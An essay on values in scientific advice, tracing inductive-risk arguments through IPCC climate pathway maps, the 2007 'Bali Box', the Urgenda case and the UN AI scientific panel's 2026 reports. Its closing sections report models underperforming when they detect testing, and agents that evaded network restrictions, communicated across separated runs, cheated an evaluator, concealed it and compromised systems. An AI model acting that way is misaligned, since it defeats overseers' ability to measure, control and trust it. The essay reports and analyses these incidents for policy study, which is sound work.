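Suppose everyone agreed on which limits and routes to show. Researchers would still have to decide what to write in each entry, and the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that such decisions involve values. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
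3. A scientist must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

Rudner compared a hypothesis about a drug with one about belt buckles. A factory wants to know whether a batch of a drug is free of a dangerous amount of a toxic ingredient, and whether a batch of buckles is free of defects. Suppose the evidence makes each hypothesis 95% likely. Let a be the loss from wrongly accepting the hypothesis and b the loss from wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it then makes sense only if its probability is higher than

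a ÷ (a + b)

For the buckles, suppose that either mistake costs $1,000. The threshold is 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 50%, so the factory should accept a batch that is 95% likely to be good. For the drug, wrongly rejecting a good batch still costs $1,000, but accepting a poisonous one does harm that the factory values at $1 million. The threshold is now 1,000,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 99.9%, so 95% is too low. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, and only the judgement about harm differs.

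*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) describes how the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer at low doses. Scientists have to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide between a model in which small doses are harmless and one in which every dose adds some risk. If they wrongly find dioxins dangerous, regulators will shut down useful businesses, and if they wrongly find them harmless, the public will remain exposed. Errors can therefore enter at every stage of the research, before anyone writes a conclusion.

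A scientist might avoid the value judgement by rolling a die to choose between the models. Betz grants that it is not obvious which values such a scientist would be adopting. On Douglas's version of the argument, rolling a die would still be irresponsible, because public decisions depend on the result and a scientist who knows that a mistake could hurt people ought to consider the harm.

### Whether mapmakers only postpone the judgement

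Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that research involves values, and leave the final choice to politicians. In the chapter *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*, Joyce Havstad and Brown (2017) object that this mapmaker model only defers the value judgement. By the time politicians receive the map, scientists have already made many choices of the kind Rudner described, and the politicians cannot go back and change them.

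The screening of scenarios for the next IPCC report illustrates this. Riahi's team usually let a scenario miss the recent data by up to 25%, while the modellers' association allows only 20% for some emissions. With too tight a tolerance, the panel may throw out a route that is still open and make a limit look harder to meet than it is, while too loose a tolerance may keep a route that has closed and give governments false hope. Whether 20% or 25% is right depends partly on which of these mistakes is worse. Someone who most fears dangerous warming might worry more about wrongly giving up on a strict limit, while someone who most fears wasted public money might worry more about chasing an impossible one.

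*Climate science advice and values* (2024), a philosophy thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tests the pragmatic-enlightened model on the IPCC and concludes that handing responsibility for these choices to politicians does not work, because the task is too complex and every decision along the way involves values. As a rough illustration of the complexity, a map that depends on only 20 choices with two options each has 2²⁰ possible versions. That is more than a million, too many for anyone to run or for a minister to read.

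The thesis argues that empirical studies of stakeholder participation could help repair some of the model's faults, not that panels should abandon it. That seems sensible for choices that people outside research can understand, such as whether to count a route that needs vast plantations. This approach will help much less with a setting deep inside a computer model whose effect even the modellers have not measured.

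### Hedged claims and passing the buck

Philosophers have tried to answer Rudner's argument in several ways, some of which *Inductive Risk* reviews. Isaac Levi separated accepting a claim as true from acting on it. Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses and could report probabilities instead. On this view, the chemist reports "95%" and the factory decides what to do with the batch. Hatchwell recently defended Jeffrey's answer in *Individual values and inductive risk*, using newer theories about how to model rational belief.

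Betz's own reply is the most useful one for a panel because it does not require a probability for everything. He rejects the simple form of Rudner's first step. Scientists who advise governments do not have to choose between "dioxins cause cancer at this dose" and "they do not". They can report a range, run several models, vary the statistical threshold, or say only that an outcome is possible. They can also state what they find if a given rate of error is accepted.

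A scientist who makes a conditional claim puts the disputed assumption in the "if" part of the sentence instead of asserting it, so readers who reject the assumption can set the result aside. A mapping statement works the same way, with its goal G and assumptions A in the "if" part. Betz points out that Douglas herself recommends making claims conditional on value assumptions, so the two sides differ less in practice than in theory.

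Douglas argues that hedging doesn't remove the problem, because a scientist who reports an uncertainty range must still judge that the range is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Nobody thinks a minister needs a scientist's value judgement to rely on such facts. In the extreme case, scientists can say that they do not know. As an example, he cites the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. If a process is poorly understood, the authors should say so. If they know only the direction of a change, they should give only the direction, and so on up to a full probability distribution. Betz does not claim that the IPCC always follows this guidance well.

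I think Betz is right that careful wording removes much of the problem, but it makes claims safer by making them vaguer.

"Keeping to 2°C would make world GDP in 2050 about 2% smaller" is useful to a finance minister. "It is possible that keeping to 2°C would make GDP smaller" is nearly certain but almost useless, because the same is true of 1.5°C and 2.5°C. If a panel hedged every entry this much, its map would show no differences between the limits.

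In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2022), the philosopher Mathias Frisch makes a moral objection to hedging. Drawing on climate policy debates, he argues that scientists must not "pass the buck" and ought to give their scientific judgement if they can and the public debate needs it. A panel could break this rule with a true mapping statement. Suppose its members all privately doubt that carbon capture will work on a large scale, but write only that 2°C is affordable if it does. They would be withholding the judgement that readers most need.

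Betz had partly anticipated the charge. He insists that a good hedged claim tells politicians everything scientists know, and that hedging does not mean leaving them to interpret raw evidence. By that standard, the authors in the example have hedged badly, because they left out their doubts, which are part of what they know. A panel can satisfy both philosophers by stating how likely it thinks each important assumption is to hold. These estimates carry some inductive risk, but everyone can see and challenge them.

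*Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022) takes a similar middle position on science in general. Dressel concludes that the argument from inductive risk does not completely refute the ideal of value-free science, but that in some cases even a perfect scientist should use moral or political values, and can do so without prescribing or wishful thinking.

In practice, a choice matters to a map's neutrality if it changes the comparison between limits. If a 20% tolerance and a 25% tolerance give nearly the same costs, the panel can pick one and state which it used. If one of them removes 1.5°C from the map, the panel should publish both results. Havstad and Brown's criticism still holds for choices that nobody has thought to test. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to find every uncertainty, but he considers this a practical difficulty that doesn't undermine the ideal.

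### When people pay

Even with the routes and the evidence settled, a panel has to decide how to add up costs that fall on different people at different times. Economists often calculate the discount rate with a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = impatience + (inequality aversion × growth rate)

Impatience is the rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. Inequality aversion measures how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer. If the economy grows, future people will be richer, so their dollars count for less. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, stresses that the discounting formula contains value judgements about inequality and risk, although its result looks like a technical setting.

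If income per person grows by 1.5% a year, two sets of values that economists have used give different discount rates. Impatience of 0.1% and inequality aversion of 1 give 1.6%, while 1.5% and 3 give 6%. A model might have to choose between capturing a tonne of CO₂ at a factory today for $90 and having machines remove it from the air in 50 years for $250. At 1.6%, the later cost counts as about $113, so the model selects capture today. At 6%, it counts as about $14, so the model selects later removal, which leaves the job, and the risk that the machines will not work, to people who are mostly not yet born. Part of the reliance on later removal may therefore come from the discount rate, and a reader who knows only the total cost will not see this.

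One defence of the higher rate is that richer people should pay more. But Frank notes that the same inequality aversion could apply between people alive now. With inequality aversion set to 1, a dollar counts ten times as much to a person with a tenth of the income. Models that treat society as one average person leave this comparison out, so they account for the wealth of future generations but not for poverty today. Frank, following Frisch, describes this as arguably a non-egalitarian value judgement.

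Choices other than discounting matter too. Frank cites the economist Simon Dietz, who estimated the damage done by one extra tonne of CO₂ in a world that stabilises greenhouse gases at 550 ppm, allowing for catastrophes that could destroy up to 99% of consumption. His average was $378 with the first set of values above and $224 with the second. A 2010 US government estimate, which used the same model but a 2.5% discount rate and a milder treatment of catastrophe, was about $43. The figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap between Dietz's estimates and the government's is much larger than the gap between his own two. These estimates of damage come from cost-benefit models, so they do not affect Working Group III's cost figures, but they would affect any map that showed the cost of a limit alongside the harm it prevents.

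A panel can answer the objection about discounting better than it can answer the other objections, because it can rerun the model at several discount rates and publish the results side by side.

### Who pays

A model that minimises the world's total cost puts each emissions cut wherever it is cheapest, which is often in a poorer country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has two countries, with incomes of $2,000 billion and $100 billion. Together they must cut emissions by 100 million tonnes, at $100 a tonne in the rich country or $20 in the poor one. The cheapest solution puts the whole cut in the poor country, for $2 billion. Paying for it would take 2% of the poor country's income or 0.1% of the rich country's.

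Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined the regional results of more than 500 of the sixth report's scenarios in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2024). Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of Asia have about 60% of the world's people, but in the scenarios their income per person is still below the world average in 2050. They concluded that the scenarios carry today's inequality into the future.

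The 60% figure is less striking than it sounds. A few very rich regions pull up the average, so in any unequal world most people live in places below it. The size of the gap, which the figure does not measure, would be better evidence. But the scenarios do assume an unequal future, and the government of a below-average region has good reason to ask why a map of climate limits should assume that its citizens will be poor.

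Modellers usually answer that their scenarios show where emissions cuts are cheapest, not who should pay. Rich countries could finance cuts elsewhere, which would keep the total cost low and share it more fairly. They also point out that regional growth is mostly an input to the models, taken from shared stories about the future, not a result of climate policy. Some modellers have begun to change those inputs. The market-driven scenario that Dombrowsky and colleagues examined assumes falling inequality and a medium to strong convergence of incomes between regions.

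The argument about financing is sound economics, but it adds a condition to the map. If the cheapest route to 2°C is fair only when rich countries transfer large sums to poor ones, the map should list those transfers among its assumptions, next to carbon capture, with an estimate of how likely they are. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessments to identify the winners and losers of each option, and regional costs would be the obvious place to start. In the two-country example, the world loses about 0.1% of its income whichever country pays, so a map that gives only the global total does not show whether the costs are shared fairly.

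## What governments do with conditional findings

Even when a panel builds a fair map, the people who use it may drop its conditions. A mapping statement becomes useful to a government only after someone has chosen the limit, and leaving out the "if" is then ordinary reasoning. Anyone who has adopted the 2°C limit, and who accepts the goal and assumptions behind the map's entry, can conclude that the measures are required.

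When people cite a conditional finding without its "if", the explanation may be worrying or innocent. They may have turned the map into a prescription, because a number is easier to repeat than its conditions. Or governments may have already chosen the limit and been using the map as intended. Telling which explanation is right requires knowing who chose the limit and whether the people citing the number also accepted its assumptions.

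### The box on page 776

The 2007 report of the IPCC's Working Group III has a small table on page 776 that climate negotiators came to call the "Bali Box". The section around it, *Implications of regime stringency*, reviewed studies of how countries might share the work of meeting different limits on greenhouse gases. In the version below, "rich countries" means the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the 1992 climate convention, and their cuts are relative to 1990.

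| Greenhouse gases in the air | Rich countries by 2020 | Rich countries by 2050 | Developing countries by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 25–40% cut | 80–95% cut | Substantially below expected emissions in Latin America, the Middle East, East Asia and centrally planned Asia |
| 550 ppm | 10–30% cut | 40–90% cut | Below expected emissions in Latin America, the Middle East and East Asia |
| 650 ppm | 0–25% cut | 30–80% cut | As expected without a limit |

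The table was a pathway map because it compared three limits on the same terms, although it left out the costs. Read with its notes, the top row means roughly that if the world is to stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 ppm after temporarily exceeding that level, and if countries share the effort by some mixture of the rules researchers had studied, then rich countries as a group must emit 25–40% less in 2020 than in 1990, while emissions in much of the developing world fall well below their expected course.

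The second "if" caused most of the trouble. One of the sharing rules would gradually equalise emissions per person, and another would give countries stricter duties in stages. The authors pooled the results of rules like these into a single range. They left out the extreme cases in which either group of countries made all the emission cuts, and they warned that the range did not imply political feasibility. But two social scientists who studied the box, Lahn and Sundqvist (2016), report in *Science as a "fixed point"?* that the authors had also dropped some proposals as politically unrealistic.

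At the UN climate conference in Bali in December 2007, the European Union and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, both wanted the 25–40% range to guide the next treaty. The EU had already promised a 20% cut, or 30% if others made comparable efforts, so the range suited it. The G77 wanted deep cuts from rich countries and could now support that demand with an IPCC figure. The United States resisted, and as a compromise the conference's decision mentioned the box only in a footnote with page numbers, including page 776, which lists all three limits.

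Few negotiators were interested in the other two rows, because only the 450 ppm row seemed compatible with the EU's proposed 2°C limit. Governments that opposed 2°C wanted either a stricter limit or no number at all. Lahn and Sundqvist report that many participants came to treat the 25–40% range as a "fixed point" supplied by science.

In 2008 Michel den Elzen and Niklas Höhne, who had helped write the box, published a paper which estimated that if rich countries cut their emissions by 25–40%, developing countries would have to keep theirs 15–30% below expected levels. They also explained the box to negotiators in a presentation called *Emission reduction trade-offs for meeting concentration targets*.

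The new figure followed from the old one by subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit allows the world to emit 40 billion tonnes in 2020, that rich countries emitted 18 billion in 1990, and that developing countries are expected to emit 35 billion in 2020. If rich countries cut their 1990 emissions by 25%, they still emit 13.5 billion, which leaves developing countries 26.5 billion, or 24% less than expected. If rich countries cut by 40%, developing countries need to be only 17% below their expected emissions. Under the same global limit, accepting a range for one group therefore means accepting a matching range for the other.

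In March 2009 the EU put 15–30% into its position for the Copenhagen conference. That same month, at a technical briefing in Bonn, delegates from countries including India and Bolivia asked Höhne where the division between rich and poor countries came from, why the box used 2020, and what had motivated him personally. Developing countries had used the box to press the rich ones, but now they attacked it as political. Lahn and Sundqvist think the dispute added to the tensions behind Copenhagen's failure to produce a treaty.

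Negotiators did sometimes keep the condition. A working group on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set targets for rich countries, noted in 2007 that the ranges would be significantly higher if only rich countries were assumed to make cuts. In 2010, at Cancun, the protocol's members recorded the IPCC's finding that reaching the lowest levels it had assessed "would require" cuts of 25–40% from rich countries as a group. In a separate paragraph, they made their own request, urging those countries to raise their ambitions accordingly.

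### From a range to a court order

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch citizens' platform for sustainability, asked its government to cut national emissions by 40% by 2020, and later sued. The Hague District Court (2015) ordered the state to cut them by at least 25%. Existing policy would have achieved 17% at most, which the judges said was below the norm "deemed necessary in climate science and international climate policy".

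The judges reproduced the whole box in the judgment, including the looser limits and the notes, so they had the conditions available to them. But several of those conditions were missing from the order.

The judges misstated the origin of the limit. They quoted the IPCC's statement that warming of about 1.5 to 2.5°C poses significant risks to many unique and threatened systems, but reported it as a finding that any warming above 2°C would be dangerous and irreversible. They added that the IPCC had not changed the "2°C target" in its next report, although the IPCC had never set such a target.

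Another condition was that the range applied to rich countries as a group. The box's authors had written that cuts for individual countries might fall outside it, but the judges applied it to the Netherlands alone.

"Necessary" was also too strong. The judgment quotes the IPCC's 2014 finding that countries' pledges for 2020 were not on a cost-effective course to 2°C but did not rule 2°C out. The judges replied that postponing cuts would be more expensive and would depend on unproven technology. Higher cost and risk are sensible reasons to cut early, but someone willing to take more risk could accept all the evidence and still choose a slower course.

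The Dutch state, however, had already accepted much of this. It agreed that warming should stay below 2°C and that emissions should be 80–95% lower by 2050. Until about 2010 its target for 2020 had been a 30% cut, and in 2009 the cabinet had said that cuts of 25–40% were needed to keep 2°C within reach. It gave the court no new science or evidence of excessive cost to explain why it then lowered the target. The judges chose 25%, the bottom of the range, to leave the government as much discretion as they could.

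The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order with more careful reasoning. Its summary again tied the IPCC's range to a limit, with rich countries having to cut emissions by 25–40% to hold warming to 2°C. The court agreed with the state that the range was not binding in itself, but gave it weight because nearly every government had repeatedly called for cuts of that size since 2007, and because European human rights law requires judges to consider widely shared international standards when deciding what a state owes its people. The government could have justified a different course, but it had not explained why a 20% cut by 2020 within the EU was responsible. The court added that judges may impose such a duty only in clear-cut cases.

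The innocent explanation is largely right about the limit, because Dutch governments, the EU and eventually almost all countries had adopted 2°C, and the Supreme Court based the obligation on their agreement. The worrying explanation is closer to the truth about the sharing rule. Developing countries had openly rejected the division behind the range, and no government had chosen the mixture of rules that den Elzen and Höhne pooled. The order may still have been fair, since a rich country with high emissions per person would face substantial cuts under many of those rules. But the number depended on a judgement about fairness that most people citing it had not noticed.

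The IPCC's 2014 report contained no new version of the box, although many people expected one. It described several ways of sharing the effort without combining them, and stated that choosing between them involves ethics. Lahn and Sundqvist call this a retreat. They think people who expect "pure science" will dismiss a finding as "pure politics" once they find a value judgement in it, so the IPCC would do better to admit that such numbers mix science and politics.

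### What governments cut in Berlin

Governments approved the summary of that report in Berlin between 7 and 12 April 2014. According to the IPCC's record of the session (2014), the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, opened the meeting by describing the report as an assessment of pathways for reducing emissions and limiting warming. But the session became famous for a dispute about past emissions.

The draft summary sorted countries into four groups by income. Carbon Brief reported that, under this grouping, the richest countries' emissions had begun to level off over the previous decade, while those of upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. This finding was conditional too, but the condition was the choice to group countries by income.

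Delegates from India, China, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, the Bahamas, Brazil and Botswana were among those who objected, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine published by a network of campaigners in developing countries. They said income groups did not match the IPCC's usual practice. They also argued that keeping a country permanently in one group while its circumstances change can distort a study's results.

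Suppose a poor country emitted 2 billion tonnes in 1990, and by 2010 it had become a middle-income country emitting 8 billion. A graph that groups countries by their 2010 income would add the 6 billion tonnes of growth to the middle-income group, while one that uses 1990 income would add it to the poorest group. Both graphs would be accurate, but readers could draw very different conclusions about who caused the increase.

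The unsettled question of who should cut emissions lay behind the technical objection. Diego Pacheco, the head of Bolivia's delegation, said developing countries feared that the graphs would help industrialised countries reframe the debate about sharing the burden. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the deleted graphs favoured different sides. Total emissions by income group might suggest ambitious targets for China and other emerging economies, while emissions per person might suggest them for the United States, other rich countries and the oil-producing Gulf states.

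Since the summary needs everyone's agreement, governments removed the disputed graphs and text. The material stayed in the report's longer Technical Summary and in its chapters, which the line-by-line approval does not affect, but far fewer people read those. The economist Robert Stavins, one of the report's authors, wrote on his blog, as quoted by National Geographic (2014), that negotiators had dealt with disagreement by deleting whatever made any one government uncomfortable. He said this removed almost 75% of the text in the section he had worked on, which covered international cooperation. Other parts of the summary lost much less.

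*Science* published three commentaries by the report's authors that July. "Getting serious about categorizing countries", by David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, argued that future agreements must include the countries whose emissions had soared. The governments of those countries had feared this use of the graphs. Victor also told National Geographic that in an ideal world there would be a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists. *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), discussed the effect of how authors group and display their data. Edenhofer and Minx described experts as mapmakers in the third commentary. Edenhofer told PIK that the report, including its summaries, remained firmly based on science, but he regretted the lack of agreement on text evaluating past climate policies.

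Delegates did not object in the same way to mapping limits. The summary kept its comparison of concentration levels and the cost of meeting 2°C. Governments had agreed on 2°C at Cancun, so a finding about what it required threatened few of them, but they still disagreed about who should do the work. Berlin indirectly supports the worrying explanation, because governments removed accurate descriptions that they expected readers to treat as verdicts on who was responsible. It also supports the innocent explanation, because the findings they left alone were mostly about a limit they had already chosen.

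### The special report and the "12 years"

When governments included 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement, they also invited the IPCC to report on the effects of that much warming and on emission pathways consistent with it.

The IPCC published the special report in October 2018. Its Summary for Policymakers states that in model pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In half of these pathways, the fall by 2030 is between 40 and 60%. In pathways that limit warming to 2°C, emissions fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070. The summary also states that warming will probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continues at its current rate.

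*The Guardian*, a British newspaper, combined two statements from the report into a warning that the world had 12 years to "limit climate change catastrophe". Activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement adopted the claim, as did the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. *Communications* (2022), a chapter in the critical study of the IPCC that Hulme and De Pryck introduced, traces how the claim spread and calls this arguably one of the greatest political effects of any IPCC report.

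The headline had a basis, since 2030 is twelve years after 2018 and anyone who wants to meet 1.5°C without much overshoot has good reason to treat the 2030 figure as urgent. But the headline equated missing 1.5°C with catastrophe, which is a judgement about how much damage people should accept, and many readers thought the catastrophe would begin in 2030. The headline also left out the entry for 2°C, which would have shown what remained possible if the world missed the stricter limit. Several prominent climate scientists publicly objected to the idea of a "cliff edge" in 2030.

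The IPCC issued no official clarification. Under its communications strategy, its spokespeople must avoid anything that might sound like advocacy, and it does not regard other organisations' accounts of its reports as its own products. The chapter describes a new difficulty for the IPCC, which had spent years building an authoritative voice to withstand climate sceptics. Critics were now accusing people who wanted faster action of misreading the IPCC.

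Governments treated the same report more cautiously. At the UN conference in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" its findings, even though governments had asked for the report by consensus. The conference instead welcomed the report's "timely completion". Three years later, in the Glasgow Climate Pact, governments resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C and recognised that doing so "requires" a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 relative to 2010.

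The pact supports the innocent explanation better than the other examples, because governments stated the limit, adopted it openly and then cited what it would take. They still lost some of the conditions. The pact doesn't mention overshoot or the 40–60% range, and "requires" turns a typical result of the pathways into a necessity. The 45% also isn't directly comparable with the 43% cut in the sixth report's table, though a reader who compares them might think the task had become slightly easier. The 45% covers only carbon dioxide and starts from 2010, while the 43% covers all greenhouse gases and starts from 2019, by which time emissions had grown.

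### Keeping the condition attached

The Hague judges copied out the clear warnings in the notes beneath the 2007 box and still described the cuts as "necessary". Conditions that matter should therefore be in the same sentence as the number. A panel can also put two limits in that sentence, for example "a cut of about 45% by 2030 for 1.5°C, or about 25% for 2°C", so that a journalist who quotes only one has to leave out the other deliberately.

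The IPCC's 2007 box would have been better if it had shown the results for each sharing rule separately, with the figures for rich and developing countries side by side. Urgenda's lawyers would then have had to say which rule they thought the Netherlands should follow, and the state could have argued for another. This would have made the case harder to win, and perhaps the order less likely. The IPCC moved in this direction in 2014, but readers then no longer had a single figure for rich countries. Panels face a trade-off, since negotiators and judges valued the box largely because it hid the disagreement over sharing rules.

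The Berlin dispute might have been milder if authors and governments had settled the groupings when they agreed on the report's outline, before anyone had seen the results. The authors could then have shown the same emissions by income, by region and by the convention's categories. Victor's firmer separation would protect the text better but weaken the commitment that governments make when they approve a summary together. Edenhofer warned PIK that the IPCC must find a way to present policy assessments in approved summaries or risk becoming less relevant.

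Anyone who cites a map can also separate the finding from the decision, as the negotiators did at Cancun and Glasgow. One sentence reports what meeting a limit would require, and another adopts the limit in the government's own name. The Supreme Court similarly attributed the range to the IPCC and its legal weight to the agreement among states. A panel cannot force its readers to write this way, but it can word its findings so that they are easy to copy.

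The panel can also correct people who cite a finding without its condition, including those who do so for a cause its members support. A correction in 2018 would have needed only a few lines: "Pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. For 2°C the cut is about 25%. Neither figure means that a catastrophe begins in 2030."

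## What AI panels may say about limits, and what they have said

No AI panel appears to have published anything like the IPCC's 2007 box, where a negotiator or judge could look up several limits and what each would require. The panels' mandates do not explain this, because at most they forbid recommending a limit, and none forbids comparing several.

### The UN panel's mandate

People who first called for an "IPCC for AI" mostly wanted a body that would inform governments. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for an independent panel that would tell governments what AI systems can do and predict what was coming. A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on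 AI Released* (2026). Member states agreed to create one that month and spent several months in 2025 negotiating its terms, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under it, the AI panel must synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It may add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. The "non-prescriptive" wording was already in a June 2025 draft, so it does not look like a late concession.

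This rule allows mapping. The panel may not write "adopt threshold L", but it may describe what L and two alternatives would each require. Two other parts of the mandate would restrict mapping more.

One restriction is the reference to existing research. The IPCC works under a similar restriction, but modelling teams sent it more than two thousand scenarios for its sixth report. No comparable collection exists for AI thresholds, so a panel that only synthesises would have little to put in most entries. The climate example suggests that governments can change this by asking, since modellers published far more 1.5°C scenarios after governments requested a special report on that limit.

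The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain. Panel members have taken this to exclude even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology, to the extent that it concerns the military. Suppose the panel mapped several thresholds for hacking ability. A government would want to know how much each would hold back its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, and those of its rivals. The panel could not answer, and it would have to mark the gap, because otherwise a finance ministry and a defence ministry could read the same entry and reach opposite conclusions about how burdensome the limit is.

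The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. António Guterres said they came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer Plus. The members had full discretion over their first report, which represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. Governments do not approve the panel's text, so delegates cannot delete an awkward graph, as they did in Berlin in 2014. But governments also have not accepted the findings, so one that dislikes an entry in a map can ignore it.

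Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. The United States has already objected on political grounds. Its representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members was not transparent. A pathway map would not take authority from any country, because it would not choose a limit. But it would have little effect in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, if officials there distrusted the people who made it.

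### What the panel wrote in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members describe their work as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. Most of the report does that, but some sentences do something other than inform.

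| What the panel wrote, in short | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Developers define their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or external verification | Informing |
| If AI agents keep improving at the present rate, they will soon do programming tasks that take people days or weeks | Informing: the "if" belongs to a forecast |
| With investment in skills and institutions, AI can create good jobs; without it, AI may widen inequality | Incomplete mapping: no amounts, costs or alternatives |
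| AI is not ready for high-stakes use in a language until someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for that context | Prescribing, because "ready" implies an acceptable level of error |
| A balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures | Prescribing, because "balanced" recommends |

Few people would dispute the fourth statement. The panel's evidence includes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". But someone still has to decide how rare such errors must become before a clinic may use the system. A clinic with no interpreter might accept more errors than a hospital with several.

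The panel also described a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". It named the existing venues, including the AI summits and the standards bodies, and called each of them thematic, partial and ad hoc. It did not compare what the venues cost or achieve. Readers who distrust the UN will notice that the UN created the panel, and the panel gave them no evidence to check its judgment against.

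The panel's findings about thresholds are more useful for mapping pathways. Companies largely design the safety tests they must pass, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and may then perform below their actual ability on tests of dangerous abilities. The reliability of a threshold based on a test score therefore depends on the quality of the test and the access that evaluators have.

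The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments. Some have no way of measuring their results, others measure only inputs, and the panel concluded that evidence of their effectiveness in the real world "remains thin". This is the report's most discouraging finding for pathway mapping, because a panel can't say which measures developers must take to keep within a limit without knowing what those measures do. The benefits of a limit are also uncertain. The panel reported that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

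One table in the report comes close to mapping. It compares four ways of releasing a model: keeping it proprietary, publishing its weights (the numbers set in training that make the model work), also publishing some of what is needed to reproduce it, and developing it entirely in the open. The panel rated the control other people gain as rising from none for the first to maximum for the last. It rated the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for a proprietary model and almost none for the rest.

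This does treat several options on the same terms, but the options are kinds of access, and the panel rated them without saying how capable the model is. A model that forecasts crop yields needs little control, but a model like Astra needs more. The panel also did not state the standard behind the word "insufficient". The main benefits of open models, such as local medical imaging and crop forecasts in poorer countries, appear in a separate part of the report, much as the IPCC puts the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it in separate volumes. Readers have to combine the two parts to see what a restriction on open release would sacrifice.

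Guterres, who launched the report with the panel's co-chairs, separated recommendations from evidence more clearly than the report did. In the UN Secretary-General's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew what he called a single lesson, told governments "Do not wait", and then gave the floor to the scientists "in full respect for the Panel's independence". The recommendation was his, so governments could dispute it without disputing the panel's evidence.

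### The September brief

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was published on 21 September and dealt with an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Between May and July, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. The brief did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It made no recommendations, but reviewed practices in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options for decision-makers.

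That makes the brief a good example of Pielke's honest broker, but its list of options falls far short of a pathway map. Readers learn that aviation relies on incident reports and independent scrutiny, but not how much either would reduce the chance of another breakout or what it would cost a developer.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in the press release that three long-predicted ingredients of losing control had come together. The agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. A capability threshold addresses only the agents' abilities. Someone comparing limits could also look at rules about the environment, such as which models may access the internet during tests, and ask whether these rules provide the same protection at lower cost.

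The brief's wording was less restrained in places. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's claims that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed, and that this shows why several layers of safeguards "need to be combined". That may well be right, but if four layers failed in one incident, they may share weaknesses, and adding a fifth might help less than people expect. A map entry would have to estimate how often the layers fail together.

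The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), went further still by quoting a member, Qinghua Lu: "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". A UN News story, republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), then reported that the panel had called for safeguards to change. The panel's own press release had supplied the recommendation that the brief avoided, so the journalists had not dropped a condition, unlike the newspaper that announced "12 years" in 2018.

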